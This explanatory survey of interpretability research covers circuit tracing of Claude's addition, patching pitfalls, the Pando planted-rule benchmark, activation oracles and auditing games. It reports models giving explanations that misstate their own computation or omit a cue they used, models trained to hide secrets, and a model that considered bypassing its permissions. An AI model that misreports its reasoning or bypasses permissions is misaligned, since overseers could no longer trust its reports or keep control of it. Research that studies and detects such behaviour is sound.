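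In McCracken and colleagues' account, each frequency in a trained network does something similar but less exact. It favours a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the frequencies favour. Clock and Pizza networks both work this way, and so do simpler networks without attention. McCracken and colleagues compare these networks to programs that search a maze by the same strategy but store their lists differently.

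They tested the account on networks with one to four layers and on moduli of very different sizes. The number of frequencies in the trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as they had expected from their calculation. This is good evidence that the networks share a structure that the comparison of Clock and Pizza left out.

The two papers are mostly compatible, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. The abstract algorithm predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will need. It doesn't predict that a network reduced to one circle will fail on 10 + 4 and succeed on 8 + 6, because that depends on whether the network multiplies coordinates or averages them. Under causal abstraction, both descriptions can be correct, since one network can implement both a detailed algorithm and a more general one. A claim that two models "do the same computation"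 therefore needs to specify the level of description.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models are far larger than these networks, and each of their neurons usually responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic for dealing with this, and applies it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

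They first train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using up to 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 6. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

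To study one prompt, the researchers add terms that correct the replacement's errors and hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. One feature's direct influence on another is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight, so the researchers can draw all the influences as a graph. They then remove its weakest parts and group similar features by hand.

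Ameisen and colleagues point out that a replacement model can match the original model's output without using the same mechanism. A graph of the replacement is therefore a hypothesis about the original, and they test it by changing activations in the original.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has parallel pathways. One estimates the sum. Its features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another finds the last digit. Its features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a *lookup* feature for that combination, which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The pathways then combine to give 95, which fits the estimate and ends in 5.

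The lookup features provide an intermediate step that the network needs, because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before a feature switches on or off, it adds up separate contributions from the two numbers. A feature that was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for this conversation contained the same parallel pathways as before. As Claude said, 6 and 9 determine the last digit, but in the graph the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum, not a carried 1.

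Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

Changing the numbers in the prompt would not have revealed the difference, because both methods give 96 for 37 + 59. Mistakes might not reveal it either. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 86, and so could a model that finds the right last digit but estimates the sum too low.

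### What the interventions confirmed

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing groups of features, setting each activation to the negative of its original value. Reversing the feature for a last digit of 6 or 9 suppressed the last-digit pathway but left the estimate mostly intact. Reversing the features for the approximate size of either number suppressed the estimate but did not change the last digit. This is good evidence that the two pathways are at least partly separate in the original model.

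The exact outputs are harder to interpret, and Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to make too much of patterns in them. Reversing the feature for "ends in 6" made Claude answer 98, which is consistent with the model adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing the feature for "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91.

A more specific test used an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active. The model had to predict the year of publication, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. It predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The new last digit could be predicted from the graph, so this is better evidence than an experiment that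 only makes the answer wrong.

These experiments support the main pathways in the graph but not every arrow in it. Lindsey and colleagues held attention fixed in their interventions too, so the results don't explain why the model moved information from one position to another. For some features, the way they applied a change guaranteed that its effects would match the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

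"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports that its method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are successes. The addition case shows that a model can describe one method while using another, but not how often this happens.

### Causes that patching misses

Redundancy causes the same problem inside a network as in the context. Suppose two attention heads each carry the information that "managers" is plural, and either is enough to produce "are". An experimenter runs the model on "The managers" and replaces one head's activation with its value from "The manager". The other head still carries the plural, so the output doesn't change. Replacing only the second head's activation doesn't change the output either, so both heads get an indirect effect of zero.

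Patching in the opposite direction would find these heads. If the experimenter runs the model on "The manager" and patches in either head's activation from "The managers", "are" becomes likely. But this direction misses heads that work only as a pair, because patching in one of them alone has no effect. Finding no effect in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a head is uninvolved, unless the experimenter has also patched in the other direction.

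Trying both directions still isn't enough when many components interact. Patching one component at a time takes one run per component, but a complete account would take a run for every possible subset, as *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out. Even the 32 heads in Todd and colleagues' small network have about 4.3 billion subsets. *Matryoshka Attribution* instead trains a ranking of the components, so that whatever number of top-ranked components keep their original activations, the model keeps its original output. The method leads a public benchmark for locating important components. But a small set of components can preserve the output and still leave out a redundant component that also contributed to it.

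Requiring a component to affect the final output can also hide intermediate steps. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* revisits an earlier study of how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues a list numbered 1, 2, 3 with 4. The earlier study traced this partly to a feature that promotes the next number in a sequence, but it found nothing that led to that feature. The newer paper repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain from features for single numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Including every such local influence would make the graph too large to understand, so researchers have to choose which steps to leave out.

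### Controls, and results that find nothing

A patch can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the information it was meant to carry. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for this problem and applies it to models' explanations of their own answers.

In the experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence presenting a wrong option as a domain expert's conclusion. This cue raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the four models tested attributed them to the cue in at most 1.8% of cases. When an explanation omits the cue, its text alone can't show whether the model used the cue in producing it.

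Eftekharizadeh considers three kinds of internal evidence that researchers often offer in such cases. They may find a few components that account for most of an effect, move activations from the answering run into the explaining run, or find a direction in the activations that predicts the cue. Each result could have another explanation, because the components may matter for any fluent text, almost any foreign activation may disturb the output, and a network can contain information that it never uses. Researchers can address this by comparing the original intervention with a control that matches it as closely as possible but contains no information about which option the cue named. Only the part of the effect that exceeds the control's effect counts as evidence.

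In the most promising case, a direction in one model's activations predicted the cue very well, and changing the activations along it had a larger effect than changing them along a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the cue labels across questions and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This direction carried no information about the cue but reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, a problem that the comparison with the random direction alone would not have revealed.

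None of the results in the three main models passed its control. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments didn't show that the explanations use the cue. The models may encode the cue in another direction, in a form that no single direction can capture, or in components outside the tested set. A failed patch rules out one pathway, under one kind of change and at one strength, and only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect an effect.

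A fourth model did pass on one measure, but two problems weaken the result. The changes to its activations were not the same size as those in the control. Also, the model's answer stayed the same across the two inputs being compared, so the cue in one input agreed with the answer and the cue in the other contradicted it. The effect could therefore come from the disagreement rather than from which option the cue named. Comparing two cues that both contradict the answer would help separate these explanations.

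## Tests that compare the methods against known outcomes

Changing a model's input can't settle how the network computes its output, but someone who looks inside the network may be able to predict which parts of the text the output depends on. Researchers can test this in cases where they already know which parts matter, by comparing predictions made with and without a tool that uses the network's internals.

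### Models with planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by rules the researchers had chosen. In one scenario, the model reads a description of a car and decides whether to buy it. The description has ten fields, such as brand, condition and price, and the rule uses one to four of them. A two-field rule might be to buy a used car if it costs less than $30,000 and a new car if it costs less than $60,000. The other two scenarios involve choosing films and spotting policy violations.

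The researchers trained the rule into the weights because a tool could have extracted it directly from a prompt. They also controlled the reasons the models gave, training a third of them to add a true reason to each decision, a third to add a false reason that named only irrelevant fields, and a third to give no reason. Without this control, a tool might seem to reveal a hidden rule when asking the model would have been enough to learn it.

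To test a tool, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 ten randomly chosen descriptions with the model's decisions, plus the tool's output for the same ten. GPT-5.1 wrote its best guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 used that guess to predict the model's decisions on 90 other descriptions. The tool's score is the share GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

They also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new description and Y the model's decision about it. Then

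best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the tool only repeats what the examples and the explanation show, I is zero and the tool can't improve the best possible prediction. The best possible predictor would ignore a useless tool, but GPT-5.1 may be misled by one and do worse than it would have done without it.

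The table gives the accuracy for each kind of extra information. *Sparse autoencoders* break an activation down into a few features from a large learned set, where each feature has a short description. Circuit tracing produces graphs of how such features influence one another.

| Information besides the ten examples | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
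|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only the predictor in the second row saw the models' explanations. The other rows differ between columns because each column has its own models and rules. Each figure has a 90% margin of error of about 2 points either way. Comparisons within a column are probably more precise, because all predictors saw the same examples from the same models.

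True explanations helped the predictor more than any of the internal tools did, while false ones made its predictions slightly worse than they were with the ten examples alone. When the models gave false reasons or none, gradients and relevance patching helped by about 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

### What the gradient scores measure

The two tools that helped are both forms of input attribution. To compute the gradient scores, the researchers subtract the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" and call the difference Δ. Each token t enters the network as a list of numbers, eₜ, and its gradient score is

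score(t) = ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

This measures how strongly Δ responds to tiny changes in those numbers. The score for a field, such as the price, is the sum of its tokens' scores. Relevance patching also works backward from Δ to the tokens, but uses modified rules for passing influence through each layer.

Both calculations run through the whole network, so they require access to its weights and activations. But like a deletion experiment, they produce one importance score for each part of the input and don't identify any intermediate step. Their success is evidence that a network's internals can help predict which parts of the input its output depends on, but not that anyone has found the mechanism behind that dependence.

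Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the tools' scores reflect which fields a model's rule uses. When one car model's rule used a field and another's ignored it, relevance patching gave the field a higher score in the model that used it about 90% of the time, averaged over the ten fields. Gradients did so 85% of the time, and scores from sparse autoencoders did no better than guessing. They also tested the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into predictions of words. How strongly it predicted a field's name depended mostly on which field it was, and hardly at all on whether the rule used it. Its scores for colour were usually higher in the models that ignored colour.

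Identifying the right fields was not enough to predict the decisions. For rules with four fields, relevance patching raised GPT-5.1's score for naming the correct fields from 34 to 57 out of 100, but accuracy on new descriptions rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Knowing that price matters doesn't reveal the price at which the decision changes, and a four-field rule can have up to 15 such cut-offs.

One comparison method did not look inside the network. A simple program generated 200,000 random decision trees, which are rules that check one field after another, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and combined their votes. It scored 77.1% for models without explanations, close to the 77.9% for gradients, and slightly beat gradients on the other two sets of models. The program assumed that the rule was a decision tree, which happened to be true, so knowing the kind of rule was about as useful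 as having the gradients.

### A recovered rule and the network's steps

Even someone who guessed the rule perfectly wouldn't know what steps the network takes to reach its decisions. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models store decision trees. In the car example, a network could check the car's condition and then compare the price with the limit for that condition. Or it could halve the price of every new car and then compare all prices with $30,000. Both methods give the same decision for every car, just as the two programs for exclusive-or give the same output for every input.

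Zhong and colleagues established the correct answers by changing the input. To find out which fields mattered, they gave each field 10,000 random values while holding the other fields fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the output changed more than 1% of the time. A predictor that could choose its own inputs could run much the same test and would have little need of the tools. The tools helped because the predictors had only a few random examples. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching added about 10 points for the models with false explanations or none, and its advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

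Planting rules in a very small model is also an artificial test. Zhong and colleagues consider the setting favourable, because the rules are short and the fields have names, and they think tools that fail here are unlikely to solve harder problems. That seems right for rules like these. But a tool might do better on behaviour the model learned in its original training, especially if the tool was built for the original model, as these sparse autoencoders were.

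### Predicting the effect of prompt edits

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted, using labelled claims from CHIVE, their pipeline of prompt-editing experiments. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads a transcript and a claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. For instance, the claim might be that renaming "max" and "min" would change how often Gemma misstates the range. Some predictors could first use one of three tools up to five times. The tools were a sparse autoencoder and two that describe activations in ordinary language.

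An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the activations into the oracle's own network. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder, near the start of the network, they add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

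The scaling makes the added activation the same size as the one already there. The oracle then generates a written answer to a question, such as whether the text that produced the activations was positive.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *natural-language autoencoder*, which consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The two models train together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The description therefore has to carry information about the activation, but the training objective doesn't directly check that the description is true.

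The table shows how well each predictor did on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
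| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more uses of a tool made no difference, and neither did an overnight run in which another model, Claude Fable 5, tried to improve the prompts and settings.

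### Why the readings did not help

The predictors made some use of the tools. In an early run, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25. This was correct, because Gemma still recommended a model that can't generate text after the edit.

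In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions of the activations at "xqc" mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma had produced a famous example without taking it from the prompt, and lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32. But changing the default eliminated the behaviour. The descriptions may have been accurate about what Gemma associates with the name, but they misled the predictor about where the name came from.

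For Gemma's error about randomNum, the description of Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max" helped by leading the predictor to suspect the parameter names. But the description fits more than one process that could cause the error, so it doesn't show which one does.

To look for a general reason, Karvonen and colleagues had a model search the autoencoder's descriptions for any explicit statement that the text caused the behaviour. It found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token, not only those the predictor had picked, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the predictions from the transcript improved the score by only 0.001.

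An activation comes from one run of the model, while a claim about the effect of an edit compares that run with another. A description of Gemma's activations at the word "Crew" can therefore be accurate without including what Gemma would write if the word were "Fans". Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the causal information is missing from the activations or is present in a form that current tools fail to extract. If it is missing, tools would also have to use the model's weights or circuits.

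When a tool changed a predictor's answer, the new answer was usually "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. One plausible reason is that Opus took the lack of a stated link as evidence that there was no link. If so, that is the same mistake as concluding from one failed patch that a component is uninvolved.

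### What this test leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations. They excluded activation patching and *steering*, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, because a predictor that could intervene would be running something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't show whether patching is useful. It also doesn't show how well a perfect tool would do, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

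Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Anyone who can run the edit doesn't need to predict its result, so the test stands in for cases where nobody can run a clean edit, such as a model's unspoken awareness of being tested. In commentary added to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers writes that the result lowered their confidence in the tools, although they had expected the tools to be most useful in those harder cases.

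The result still matters for the harder cases. Anthropic uses such tools in its *system cards*, its reports on new models, to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it considered bypassing its permissions legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this belief is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without it, which is a claim about a different situation. They recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive evidence.

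Tools might instead be useful for suggesting explanations to test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt this for four published examples from the autoencoder paper. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because faulty training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without its cause, to two versions of Claude Opus whose training predated the paper. Each version guessed the right cause within its first three attempts in at least 60% of samples. The tool may have helped the researchers choose between possible causes, but they could probably have listed the right one without it.

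### Success in auditing games

All three kinds of tool did well in *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to hide something and investigators try to uncover it. In the activation-oracle study, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that each hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the network's internals. On a second task, where models followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that investigators using natural-language autoencoders also beat the baselines at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

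These games are a different task from predicting the effect of an edit. The secret word is absent from the conversation, so an investigator can look in the activations for a concept that nothing in the text explains. In CHIVE's claims, the cause is usually a piece of the text. When the prompt contains the word "max", a reading that mentions it is unsurprising and doesn't show whether the word affects the reply.

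Narrow training can also leave unusually clear traces in a network. For two of its three kinds of secret, including the secret words, the activation-oracle study used models whose training data was 90% ordinary chat to reduce these traces. Even so, a method that finds a secret deliberately trained into a model may not find behaviour that arose without deliberate training.

An oracle can also give a correct answer that someone could have worked out from the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text. The earlier activation-oracle study tested for this by training models on facts about invented people, then giving the models only a person's name and asking the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for the open models were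 right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without the oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore recovered some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. They also tend to guess when they are unsure, and they don't show how they reached an answer.

### Reading a state, changing it and changing the input

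Suppose an investigator finds that the activations of one of the car models encode the price. If the rule ignores price, the finding is correct, but replacing the activation or changing the price in the text doesn't affect the decision. If the rule uses price and the network also carries it by a second route, replacing the activation may not change the decision, even though changing the price in the text reverses it.

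We therefore can't infer a tool's score on one of these tasks from its score on another. An oracle that finds a secret word may not help predict what an edit will do. In *Pando*, circuit tracing's graphs were cut to about 200,000 tokens so that GPT-5.1 could read them. The method's score of 73.3% means that these shortened graphs didn't help GPT-5.1 predict new decisions, but it doesn't measure whether they represented the network's steps correctly.
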